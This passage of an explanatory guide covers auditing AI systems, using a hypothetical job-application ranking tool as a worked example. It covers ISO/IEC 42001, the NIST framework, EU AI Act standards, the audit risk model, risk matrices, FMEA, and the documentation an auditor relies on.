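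Three clauses matter most for risk, and Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide from a compliance vendor, summarises them:

- **6.1.2, risk assessment.** The organisation needs a consistent, recorded process for identifying what could go wrong, how serious and how likely it is, and which risks call for action.
- **6.1.3, risk treatment.** It has to choose controls, compare them with the list in Annex A, add any that are missing, and get management's approval.
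- **6.1.4, impact assessment.** It has to assess and document how the system's use or misuse could affect people and society, and feed the results into the risk assessment.

Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 require the organisation to carry out this work during operation, at planned intervals and when something significant changes. An auditor can therefore ask for the assessment that followed the supplier's March update, and has a finding if the company has only the original from two years ago.

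The separate impact assessment also covers harms that the IIA's narrower definition of risk can leave out. Under clause 6.1.4, the company has to consider harm to a rejected applicant even if fair hiring isn't one of its objectives.

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the training firm RiskProfs. They cover areas such as policies, data, system development and suppliers. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion in a Statement of Applicability, which is a good starting point for the auditor. For example, if a company buys its hiring tool from a supplier but has excluded the supplier controls, the auditor should ask why. Control A.5.3 covers records of impact assessments. The compliance software firm ISMS.online advises that these records should include the intended use, foreseeable misuse, the demographic groups affected and how human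 oversight helps limit harm.

The standard leaves many decisions to the organisation. ISO/IEC write in the introduction that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and companies may combine other frameworks with their own experience. A company also sets the scope of its management system, which could include its software developers but leave out the personnel department, and decides how much risk to accept. One company might investigate when women's chances of reaching the shortlist fall 5% below men's, and another only when they fall 20% below. Both could in principle conform, although the second might well be breaking discrimination law.

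Two companion documents give more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how organisations can manage risks specific to AI and build this into their other activities. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, does the same for impact assessments. Both are only guidance, so an auditor can't report a departure from either as a breach of a requirement. They are still useful when managers disagree with the auditor. If managers insist that their two-page impact assessment is normal, for example, the auditor can show them what international guidance suggests they consider.

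### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups its recommended outcomes under four functions: "govern" (set policies and responsibilities), "map" (understand the system and its context), "measure" (assess the risks) and "manage" (act on them).

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework describes each outcome as though the organisation had already achieved it, rather than using "shall" or "should". Under Govern 1.3, for example, processes "are in place" to determine how much risk management the organisation needs, given its risk tolerance. An auditor can check whether these processes exist and whether anyone follows them. But the framework gives no grounds for objecting to the tolerance itself, so a bank and a toy shop could both satisfy Govern 1.3 with very different levels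 of care.

Many organisations will want to use the NIST framework together with ISO/IEC 42001. NIST hosts a table that matches the two, based on the final draft of the ISO standard. It pairs Govern 1.3 with the clauses on risk assessment and treatment, and Govern 1.5, on monitoring and periodic review, with clauses 8.2 to 8.4. An auditor can often use the same risk register or meeting minutes for both. But provisions that cover the same subject can differ in strictness, so a company that reports good alignment with NIST may still fail a mandatory requirement (a "shall") in the ISO standard.

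### Guides from state audit offices

Government audit offices have written guides that come closer to a work programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government on behalf of Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021 for federal agencies and other organisations. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, it lists questions to ask and procedures for an auditor to carry out, so a newcomer could work from it almost directly. It also calls for a plan specific to AI to identify, analyse and reduce risks. The framework is not a law, but an agency that expects a GAO audit has good reason to read it.

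The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a guide for public auditors. It describes the risks at each stage of a machine learning project, from management and data through model development to daily use, and ways to test for them. The guide works best when a public body has built its own model and the auditor has access to the data and code. An auditor examining a hiring tool bought from a supplier cannot apply much of the section on model development and has to rely on the parts about governance and use.

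### The European standards for the AI Act

Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only to harmonised standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to show compliance some other way.

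A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing these standards, which are late. The first draft to go out for public comment was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. The delay was a main reason the EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Until the standards are finished, an auditor preparing a company for the Act has to work from its articles and the drafts.

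The same committee also adopts international standards, which can cause confusion. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records that the guidance on AI risk became a European standard in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 is going through the same process. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* shows that consultation on the European version began in November 2025, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition. A supplier could truthfully advertise that it follows "a European standard on AI", but the letters "EN" don't create the presumption, so the auditor should ask which standard the supplier means and look for it in the Official Journal.

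ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act also define risk differently. The standard defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The standard's requirements apply to an organisation, whereas most of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a particular product, and a well-run company can still sell an unsafe product.

### One safeguard under each standard

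None of these documents mentions the recruiter who reviews the hiring system's rejections. An auditor can still apply their general provisions to her work, but would ask rather different questions depending on the document.

| Standard or guide | What the auditor would ask about the review |
|---|---|
| IIA Standards | What has management defined as an adequate review, and does the recruiter's work meet it? |
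| IIA Topical Requirements | Nothing specific to AI. If third-party risk is material: does the supplier give recruiters enough information to disagree with a ranking? |
| IIA AI Auditing Framework | Who answers to the board for the review? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Which risk is the review meant to treat, and which manager approved relying on it? |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Does the review add risks of its own, such as the recruiter's prejudices? |
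| ISO/IEC 42005 | Which applicants suffer if the review fails, and how badly? |
| NIST framework | Do written roles make clear what the recruiter decides and what the system decides? |
| GAO framework | Do procedures for human supervision exist, and do staff follow them? |
| Joint guide of the audit offices | Do recruiters understand the ranking well enough to notice an error? |
| AI Act, Article 14 (no harmonised standard yet) | Can the recruiter overrule the ranking, and does she know that people tend to trust such tools too much? |

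A company could answer most of these questions with a written procedure, an organisation chart and a training record, even if the recruiter has more rejections than she can properly read. No document in the table sets a minimum time per application or a share of rejections that an effective review should overturn. The IIA's question comes closest, provided management's definition of an adequate review contains a number. If it doesn't, Standard 13.4 gives the auditor a reason to ask for one.

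### Do the standards check the wrong thing?

Critics object that standards like these cover processes and not results. An organisation can hold its meetings, sign its assessments and keep its records while its AI system treats people badly. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) gives this objection some support, reporting that most organisations now have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal auditors are often the ones who discover errors, after the output has already reached the board, a regulator or the public.

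Defenders of the standards reply that an auditor can examine a process repeatedly, while results are often hard to observe. Nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Suppose that 360 of the company's 36,000 yearly rejections, or 1%, are mistakes. A random sample of 100 rejections has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and an experienced person would have to reassess all 100. A log of which files the recruiter opened, and for how long, covers every rejection, and the auditor can run the same check next month. A process is also more likely than a test score to remain relevant when the model changes, because a rule that the company must retest after every update still applies to the new model.

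The reply is right about cost, but that doesn't justify a process that fails to achieve its purpose. If the recruiter opens every file but catches only 5% of the mistakes, the log will look excellent even though 342 of the 360 people still lose out.

The objection is also partly misdirected. The IIA allows auditors to use a control's expected results as criteria and compare them with its actual results. The NIST framework has a function for measurement, GAO's covers performance, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on monitoring and evaluation. But these documents mostly do not set a required level of performance. They leave that to management, and managers who set their own requirement may prefer one that is easy to meet, such as "a recruiter reviews all rejections".

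An auditor can push for criteria that combine the two. For example, the company might require recruiters to open every rejected file. It might also have a second recruiter, who can't see the first decision, judge 300 random rejections each quarter. If 1% of rejections are mistakes, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. At three minutes per file, the work takes 15 hours. The auditor can then check every quarter whether the second reading took place, how many rejections it overturned, and what the company did about them.

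## How does an auditor rate the risk of one system?

To rate a system, an auditor lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and how serious each harm would be without safeguards, and estimates how much the safeguards reduce that risk. Management has usually rated the system already, and the auditor redoes enough of the work to see whether the evidence supports that rating. The auditor uses a separate model to decide how much testing the system needs.

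### From a list of harms to residual risk

A risk register that just lists "bias" gives the auditor nothing to rate. A usable entry names a cause, an event and the people who bear the consequences. For the job-application system, part of the list might look like this:

| What could happen | Who bears it | Control the company relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The software misreads CVs with an unusual layout and ranks good applicants near the bottom | Those applicants | The recruiter's review |
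| The model has learned from past hiring to rank women lower for engineering posts | Women who apply | The annual bias test |
| A supplier's update changes the ranking without warning | Everyone who applies after the update | The notice clause in the contract |
| Somebody steals the CVs | Up to 40,000 applicants a year | The supplier's security duties in the contract |

Managers tend to think first of harms that would affect them, such as a lawsuit. The auditor should therefore also talk to recruiters and to people from the groups most likely to be harmed, and look for incidents at the supplier's other customers.

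To rate inherent risk, the auditor imagines the system running with no controls, and so has to decide what counts as part of the system and what counts as a control. If the supplier has built in a filter that hides applicants' names from the model, the auditor can treat it as either, but treating it as both would lower the rating twice.

Suppose again that 1% of the company's 36,000 yearly rejections are mistakes. Without controls, 360 people a year wrongly lose their chance of an interview. The recruiter doesn't have time to read all 144 rejections a day, so suppose she reads 40. If she recognises four out of five mistakes in the files she reads, she catches about 80 of the 360. That leaves a residual risk of 280 wrongly rejected people a year. The control risk, here the share of mistakes she misses, is 78%. A manager who assumed that she read every file would have estimated the residual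 risk at 72 people a year.

A second control may help less than managers expect. Two checks that each miss half of the mistakes will together miss a quarter, but only if they fail independently. If a second recruiter trusts the ranking as much as the first does, she will tend to miss the same mistakes, and together they could still miss nearly half.

Managers who lower the *likelihood* of bias in their risk register because they test for it once a year are mistaken, since the test only limits how long a biased ranking stays in use.

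Management decides whether 280 wrong rejections a year are acceptable. If it accepted the risk believing the number was 72, the auditor should report that the decision was based on a wrong figure.

### The audit risk model

Auditors use the audit risk model to work out how thorough their own tests need to be. The textbook form is:

**Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

The model needs a problem that either exists or doesn't. Suppose the problem is that the ranking unlawfully disadvantages women and the company hasn't corrected it. The auditor wants no more than a 5% risk that this problem exists and escapes the audit. The supplier trained the model on hiring records from a male-dominated industry, so the auditor puts the inherent risk at 80%. Dividing the 5% by inherent risk and control risk gives the detection risk that the auditor can afford:

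| Reliance on the company's controls | Control risk | Calculation | Detection risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% ÷ (80% × 100%) | 6.25% |
| Some | 50% | 5% ÷ (80% × 50%) | 12.5% |

An auditor who doesn't rely on the controls needs tests that would miss an existing problem at most one time in 16. If the controls would catch the problem half the time, the tests can miss it up to one time in eight, so the auditor can use a smaller sample.

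The model comes from the audit of company accounts, where the problem is a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to readers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard on audit risk, *AS 1101* (2010), requires auditors to have evidence from tests of the controls before they set control risk below the maximum. By the same logic, control risk stays at 100% until the auditor has evidence that the bias test works, even if there is a written procedure for it.

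### Why the model is only a guide

The PCAOB calls audit risk "a function of" the risk of material misstatement and detection risk, but its standard contains no equation. In an older text, since replaced, the PCAOB told auditors to evaluate inherent and control risk with professional judgement. TSCPA, an accountants' society, reports in *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* that the US standard SAS 145, by contrast, still treats the risk of misstatement as the product of inherent and control risk.

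Nobody can observe the inputs, which is one reason for caution. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* objects that multiplying them means applying mathematics to opinions, and that a planned detection risk of 9% could as easily have been half or double that. In the hiring example, the first auditor allowed a detection risk of 12.5%, but a colleague who put inherent risk at 40% would allow 25%. AccountingTools still finds the equation useful for thinking about how much evidence to collect in an audit.

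The formula can also give an acceptable audit risk without any testing. If inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 6%, audit risk is below 5% before the auditor examines any rankings. An auditor who stopped there would be basing the whole conclusion on an estimate of how well the company checks itself.

The same oversight can cause a problem and stop the controls from detecting it. If the supplier both built the ranking and designed the bias test, for example, failing to consider career breaks could bias the ranking and also make the test miss that bias. Control risk should therefore be the chance that the controls fail when this particular problem exists, which may be much higher than their average failure rate. The auditor's own tests have the same weakness if they use the supplier's data.

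Even with perfect inputs, the 5% is the chance that a company has the problem and the auditor misses it. The chance that a favourable report is wrong is higher. Among 100 companies like this one, with inherent risk at 80% and no reliance on controls, 80 would have the problem, and the auditor's tests would miss it in five of them. If the tests raise no false alarms, the 20 companies without the problem also get favourable reports, so five of the 25 favourable reports (20%) are wrong. To get this share down to 5%, the auditor would need a detection risk of about 1.3% instead of 6.25%. So when a system probably has a problem, the formula allows too little testing for a reader who wants to be 95% sure that a favourable report is right.

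### The model in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Its Article 9 requires auditors to apply the audit risk model by analysing inherent, control and detection risks for each of the platform's obligations before they begin their audit procedures. They must update the analysis if new evidence materially changes it, and include it in their report. The Article does not set a formula or target percentage.

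Auditors must consider the service and its context when they analyse risk. For example, the preamble says that an online marketplace is likely to have different inherent risks from a video-sharing platform, and it lists child users and coordinated disinformation as relevant context. Auditors must also use earlier audits of the platform and published audits of similar ones, where these exist.

The regulation's definitions of the three risks don't quite match, which is a problem for anyone who wants to multiply them. Inherent risk is the risk of *non-compliance*, but control risk is the risk that the platform's controls miss a *misstatement*, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses one. A misstatement is an omission or error in what the platform reports or in the test environment it provides. A platform that breaks the law and reports it accurately is non-compliant but has made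 no misstatement. The regulation also defines "audit risk" more broadly than usual, to cover any incorrect conclusion, including a wrongly negative one.

For features built on large language models, such as a chat function, the European Commission advises auditors to first assess whether the platform's controls are appropriate, and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, auditors should combine several methods, such as studying logs and running the system in a simulated environment. Even when the controls are strong, Article 10 requires auditors to analyse compliance with every obligation directly, and to run tests wherever they have reasonable doubts.

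A favourable result under the scheme may show only that the platform met lenient benchmarks. Auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, and an auditor who finds the platform compliant but criticises the benchmarks should still conclude "positive with comments".

The other limit is that small risks add up. Suppose a platform has 30 obligations and the auditor holds audit risk to 5% on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the audit misses at least one breach is about 79%. A reader who cares about one obligation, such as the protection of minors, should read the conclusion and risk analysis for that obligation before the overall opinion.

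### The AICPA's practice aid

Financial statement auditors now also have to consider whether a client's AI could put errors into the accounts. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, issued a practice aid called *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* that one section covers clients' use of AI and the other the auditors' own tools.

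Auditors should establish early in the engagement how much the client relies on AI for its financial reporting, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). The client may rely on AI directly, in the accounting process, or indirectly, through other parts of the business. The guidance lists data problems, model problems, hallucinations (false output presented as fact), poor explainability and bias as risks to consider.

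For example, a language model might read supplier invoices and enter the amounts in the ledger. Inherent risk includes the chance that it invents or misreads a material amount. Control risk is the chance that the clerk who compares entries with bank payments misses the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own comparison of invoices and ledger also misses it. The job-application system, by contrast, has little effect on the accounts, except perhaps through the cost of discrimination claims. Both a low rating from the financial auditor and a high one from an internal auditor examining fair hiring could therefore be right for that system.

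Auditors' own AI tools can affect detection risk, which, under the PCAOB standard, depends on how effective the audit procedures are and how carefully auditors apply them. Umesh reports that the partner leading an audit should understand the tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them appropriately. A team that uses the same language model as its client should be especially careful, because if the model's misreading caused an error in the ledger, the audit could miss it when the model makes the same misreading again.

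Bacudo reports that the AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance to the aid on assessing the risk of material misstatement and on evaluating evidence when a company uses AI. For now, auditors have a list of things that could raise a rating, but must judge for themselves how far to raise it.

### Likelihood-by-impact matrices

Managers often rate risks on a matrix. They score likelihood and impact, usually from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores or look up a colour in a grid. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists the common uses: describing the level of a risk, ranking risks, justifying an action, and rating a risk again after adding a control.

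Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends risk matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track, present complex information concisely and direct decision-makers to the highest priorities. But he warns that they can produce misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, or have an agenda.

The best-known criticism is mathematical and applies even to careful users. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a likelihood of 10–30% scores 2 and one of 30–50% scores 3, while a loss of €0.1–1 million scores 3 and one of €1–10 million scores 4. The company then rates two risks of its hiring system:

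| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of rejected applicants sues successfully | 29% | €9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | €2.61 million |
| The software fails and recruiters sort applications by hand | 31% | €0.11 million | 3 × 3 = 9 | About €34,000 |

The software failure ranks higher, although the lawsuit has an expected loss about 77 times as large. The matrix doesn't show how close 29% is to 31% or how far €9 million is from €0.11 million. Multiplying the scores adds to the error, because an impact score of 4 counts for only a third more than a 3, while each step on that scale stands for a tenfold increase in loss.

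Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the more general result about when a matrix's ranking agrees with a ranking by numbers. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one, so a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. For example, suppose both cells cover losses of €1–10 million, and the green one covers likelihoods of 10–30% while the red one covers 30–50%. The largest green risk is then almost 30% of €10 million, or €3 million, while the smallest red one is 30% of €1 million, or €0.3 million. Designers can prevent this by putting a yellow cell between them.

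The same requirement can rule out a red rating for rare catastrophes. If the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, every cell in it contains risks with an expected loss close to zero, however high the impact, so none of those cells can be red.

Rating a risk again after adding a control can also mislead. On the scale above, a control that cuts a likelihood from 49% to 31% removes more than a third of the expected loss but leaves the score unchanged, while one that cuts it from 31% to 29% removes very little of the loss but lowers the score. An auditor who sees many residual ratings just below a boundary should ask for the estimates behind them.

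Better scales can partly fix this problem. If each step in likelihood also stands for a factor of ten, and the company *adds* the two scores, both risks in the example fall into the same likelihood band and the lawsuit ranks higher. Two risks whose totals differ by one can still be in the wrong order, but by no more than a factor of ten. If their totals differ by two or more, the order is always right. This is good enough for deciding what to examine first, which is most of what an auditor needs from a matrix when planning an audit.

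### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from engineering. Analysts ask how each step of a process could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and which control would catch it. They then score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 each and multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. A high detection score means that the organisation's controls would probably miss the failure, so the score is closer to what auditors call control risk than to what they call detection risk.

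For the job-application system, part of the analysis could look like this:

| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the CV | The software drops the work history from CVs with two columns | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Ranking | An update changes the weight of career breaks | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Sending the reply | The letter has the wrong job title | 2 | 7 | 3 | 42 |

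The method is useful because it produces mechanisms an auditor can test. "Unfair ranking" is hard to check, but anyone can submit the same CV in one-column and two-column layouts and compare the results. The method also gives recruiters and engineers a reason to describe how the process really runs.

The product of the three scores has the same fault as the matrix score. With a detection score of 5, a failure with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 2 scores 100, and so does one with a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 10. The two get equal priority even if the first causes people to lose their jobs and the second is a recurring nuisance, so auditors should look at the severity score before the total.

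FMEA also fits machine learning less well than it fits a braking system. It starts from what each part is supposed to do, but a ranking model can work exactly as designed and still harm people by accurately reproducing a company's old hiring preferences. The analysis also usually takes failures one at a time, so a small reading error and a hurried recruiter may each look tolerable when the combination is not. To cover such cases, the auditor can add harmful results of normal operation to the list and follow a few job applications through the whole process.

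### Putting numbers on AI risk

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing scores with fully quantitative assessment, which uses measured quantities, ranges and probability distributions. Unlike a score, a range shows how uncertain the estimator is.

The wrong rejections are a fairly easy case. Suppose the auditor thinks that between 0.5% and 3% of the 36,000 rejections are mistakes, and that the recruiter catches between 10% and 60% of them. The number of uncaught mistakes then lies between 72 a year (few mistakes, good review) and 972 (many mistakes, poor review). The extremes are less likely than the middle, and the auditor could estimate by how much by simulating thousands of combinations drawn from the two ranges.

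Even a range this wide helps the auditor decide what to check next. If the auditor knew that the mistake rate was exactly 1%, the range would shrink to between 144 and 324 people. If the auditor knew instead that the recruiter catches 22% of mistakes, the range would be between 140 and 840. Most of the uncertainty comes from the mistake rate, so the auditor would learn more from having an experienced person reassess some rejections than from another day watching the recruiter work.

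Such estimates are harder to make for AI systems. An insurer can count past car accidents, but a hiring model that replaced an older one in March has no earlier record. People also adapt, for instance by writing CVs to suit the software. The auditor therefore needs to put a wider range around last year's frequency than the data alone would suggest, and how much wider is again a matter of judgement.

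A risk score of 3 rests on the same guess as a quantified estimate, but the guess is harder to see because no later event can show that a "3" was wrong. If an organisation instead records that it expects between 100 and 300 wrong rejections and a re-reading suggests 700, somebody has to explain the difference. Critics of quantification worry that a number looks more scientific than the guess behind it, which is a fair objection to a bare "2.3% risk of discrimination".

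### Would another auditor give the same rating?

Ratings can vary between people, just as risk classes can. Two auditors may read the same file and agree that a harm is "possible", while one means 10% and the other means 40%. Multiplying scores makes small differences larger. A disagreement of one point on each scale can nearly double the result, from 9 (3 × 3) to 16 (4 × 4).

An audit team can measure agreement the same way as for risk classes, but correcting for chance matters more if the team counts scores one point apart as agreement, because two people who pick scores from 1 to 5 at random will be within one point of each other 52% of the time. If the auditors are within one point on 80% of the risks, their agreement is only about 58% of the way from chance to perfect.

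Auditors' scores converge when the scale has concrete definitions, such as "likely means that we expect it at least once a quarter". Raters should also write down their scores and reasons before they discuss them, because otherwise the others tend to adopt the most senior person's opinion. Auditors can still agree on a wrong rating, for example if they all believe inaccurate claims in the supplier's brochure.

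### Harms to rights

Expressing risk as an expected loss in euros works for stolen laptops but works badly for unfair treatment, because a scale based on the company's losses would rate discrimination as less serious when it is less likely to be discovered.

One solution is to rate harm to people by how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Someone who loses a home after software wrongly stops a benefit may never fully recover, whereas a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. The auditor should keep this rating separate from the financial one, because averaging "severe for applicants" and "minor for the company" gives "moderate", which is inaccurate for both.

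Totals can also hide harm that falls mostly on one group. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 36,000 rejections concern disabled applicants. If 9.5% of those are mistakes, compared with 0.5% of the rest, there are 190 mistakes among disabled applicants and 170 among everyone else, but the overall rate is still 1%. For online platforms, the European Commission requires auditors to analyse whether and how the platform tested its assumptions about risk with the groups most affected. Auditors of other systems could usefully do the same.

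An auditor should report a probable breach of the law as a breach, and use the risk rating only to say how urgent it is. If discrimination law forbids the way the system ranks women, the company can't offset the breach with savings in recruiters' time, and a low score doesn't make the ranking lawful.

### Rare and severe harms

The expected loss is the same for a 1% chance of losing €100 million and a certain loss of €1 million, but the first could bankrupt a company that would survive the second. The probability is also the least reliable number in the calculation. Hardly any organisation has the data to distinguish a yearly risk of one in 1,000 from one of one in 10,000, a difference that changes the expected loss tenfold.

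Testing can't easily settle how often a system fails seriously. If a system handles 1,000 randomly chosen test applications without a serious failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At 40,000 applications a year, that rate would mean 120 serious failures.

An auditor can underestimate the risk of a system with several safeguards by assuming that they fail independently. If three controls each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all three will fail together in one case in 1,000. But if the same supplier's software produces the ranking, the bias report and the alert meant to warn the recruiter, a single faulty update could disable all three. The chance of a complete failure is then close to the chance of such an update.

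Auditors can respond by looking more closely at any harm in the top severity category, however unlikely it seems. The European Commission similarly asks auditors of platforms to consider the probability of crises and, "independently", their severity. A rule based on severity alone could flag almost any system, even a spam filter, because somebody can invent a catastrophe for it. Auditors can reasonably limit the rule by asking for a plausible path from the system to the harm, written down step by step, with the control that should stop it at each step. For a faulty update that ranks every applicant from one region last, the path is short, and the auditor can check whether anyone compares the rankings before and after each update.

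## What documents does the assessment rest on, and can they be trusted?

An auditor who estimates that 280 people a year are wrongly denied an interview bases most of that estimate on documents. The number of rejections comes from the recruitment system's records, the recruiter's duties from a written procedure, and the model's known weaknesses from what the supplier chose to write down. The people who wrote these documents often have an interest in how the audit turns out, so the auditor needs to know who wrote each one, when, and what it can prove.

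### What each document can prove

For the job-application system, an auditor would ask for roughly these:

| Document | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | What the company bought the system to do | Whether recruiters also use it for something else |
| Data records | Where the training data came from and which groups are scarce in it | Whether the model learned a bias from it |
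| Technical documentation | How the supplier designed and tested the system | How it performs on this company's applicants |
| Model card or system card | The intended use, and test results for one version | Whether the company runs that version |
| Impact assessment | Which harms the company considered, and when | Whether anybody acted on it |
| Risk register | Which risks managers accepted, and at what rating | Whether the rating was right |
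| Change history | When somebody changed the model or its settings | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Logs | What a user or the software did at a given time | Why, and how carefully |
| Incident records | Problems that somebody noticed and reported | Problems that nobody noticed |

Auditors tend to give logs more weight than purpose statements or risk registers, because logs usually record events automatically and as they happen, while the other two record what people intended or believed. Comparing two documents often reveals more than reading either alone. For example, an auditor can compare the change history with the date of the latest bias test to see whether anyone has tested the current model for bias.

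### The supplier's technical file

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write its technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, the design choices and the assumptions behind them, datasheets on the origin and labelling of the training data, accuracy for specific groups of people, human oversight measures, and changes made over the system's life. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", so the auditor knows whom to interview.

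The provider has to state what the system is designed to optimise for, and this entry is worth checking early because the objective affects which data the model can learn from. A model that predicts later job performance, for instance, has no performance data on people the company never hired, whereas one that copies recruiters' past choices can learn from every application.

The auditor may not get to see this file. The duty doesn't apply to hiring systems until December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 11*, which gives the amended text, names authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that carry out some conformity assessments) as the readers, so a customer's auditor would probably need a clause in the supply contract to see it. Smaller suppliers may provide the information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

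Without the technical file, the auditor often has only a model card, which briefly describes a model's intended use, development and performance for different groups. A system card is meant to cover the whole product around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards still concentrate on the model and leave out features such as access controls and logging. A card for the ranking software could report its accuracy correctly but omit that any recruiter can change the cut-off score.

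### The auditor's own working papers

Working papers are the auditor's record of the tests, evidence and conclusions. Unlike the company's documents, which are evidence about the hiring system, they are evidence about the audit itself. Another auditor who reads them should be able to reach the same conclusion or see exactly where she would disagree.

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* applies to financial audits, but auditors of AI could adopt most of it. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found, and who did the work and when. An entry such as "25 rejections checked, no exceptions" would fail, because the file has to identify which 25. The auditor must also keep evidence that contradicts the final conclusion. An older PCAOB text adds that initials beside checklist steps need supporting documentation too.

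The team has 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the final file. After that it can't delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. If the file doesn't show that somebody performed a test, an oral explanation alone isn't enough to prove that they did.

The working papers for an AI audit should include more than a list of the sampled job applications. A second auditor can't repeat the test from that list if the supplier has since replaced the model, so the papers should also record the model version, the settings, the exact inputs and outputs, and the number of runs. Keeping the inputs raises a privacy problem, because they include applicants' CVs and the PCAOB requires auditors to keep their files for seven years. Auditors could record only application numbers instead, but they couldn't use those numbers to retrieve applications the company had deleted.

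### Tracing one claim

Suppose the company's policy is that "recruiters review every rejection". The auditor checks this claim against the log, then checks the log against individual cases, and the claim can fail either check.

The auditor checks whether the policy defines "review", which could mean reading the application or glancing at a list of names. Without a definition, a recruiter who only glances at the names can honestly report that she complies. The auditor also checks the date, since a policy approved in October doesn't show that the same rules applied in March.

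On an average day the company sends 144 rejection letters, and the log for that day has 144 entries marked "reviewed". The auditor starts from the letters because a sample drawn from the log would miss any rejection that was never logged. For instance, the software might automatically reject everyone without a work permit, without showing the recruiter their applications.

The numbers match, so the auditor asks the system's administrator how an application gets marked "reviewed" in the log. One button marks every application on the screen. The log also records when users open files. That day the recruiter opened 40 files for about three minutes each, then marked the other 104 applications within a minute at 5.25 pm. An auditor who sampled 20 entries and looked only at the status would find all 20 in order. Comparing the same sample with the file openings would reveal, on average, about 14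 applications that nobody had read.

**The case.** The auditor then pulls some of the 40 files that the recruiter did open and checks each for the application, the ranking, the job requirements and a reason for the decision. If the reason is "not suitable" every time, the files show little more than that she opened them.

Some breaks are less obvious. Two recruiters may share a login, or an administrator may be able to edit the log. The review may be timestamped after the letter it was supposed to check. If the company deletes logs after 90 days, an audit of the whole year can trace only the last quarter, and the report should make that clear.

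In this example the auditor can report that every rejection has a review entry and that nobody opened 72% of the files. The auditor would need to test directly whether the recruiter spots mistakes in the other 28%.

### SMACTR: a document from every stage

Audits built around a trail like this owe a good deal to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google. Outside auditors usually arrive when a system may already have harmed people, so the method puts internal auditors into the development process before launch. It borrows failure analysis from aerospace, and from medical devices the design history file, the record that a manufacturer must keep to show how it developed a product. The name SMACTR comes from the five stages:

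| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors review the intended use and who could suffer from it | Ethical review, social impact assessment, the product team's requirements |
| Mapping | Auditors find out who built what, and interview them | Stakeholder map, interview records, start of the failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the development documents exist | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
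| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers decide what to do about the results | Mitigation plan, design history file, audit report |

Each stage of the audit informs the next. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photos are aged 45 or under, so the auditors know before testing that older faces need attention. In the other case, a tool that screens for child abuse, the documents could lead the company to cancel the project.

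Several of these documents have since become common, and some will be compulsory. Annex IV requires datasheets, test reports and a record of changes. Datasheets and model cards are older than SMACTR, however, so these requirements may not come from it. Developers and researchers have also added formats such as system cards, audit cards and safety cases. *PASTA* (2026) describes "compliance cards", which software can read to predict whether a system meets the AI Act, but also finds that existing templates focus more on technical capabilities than on legal obligations.

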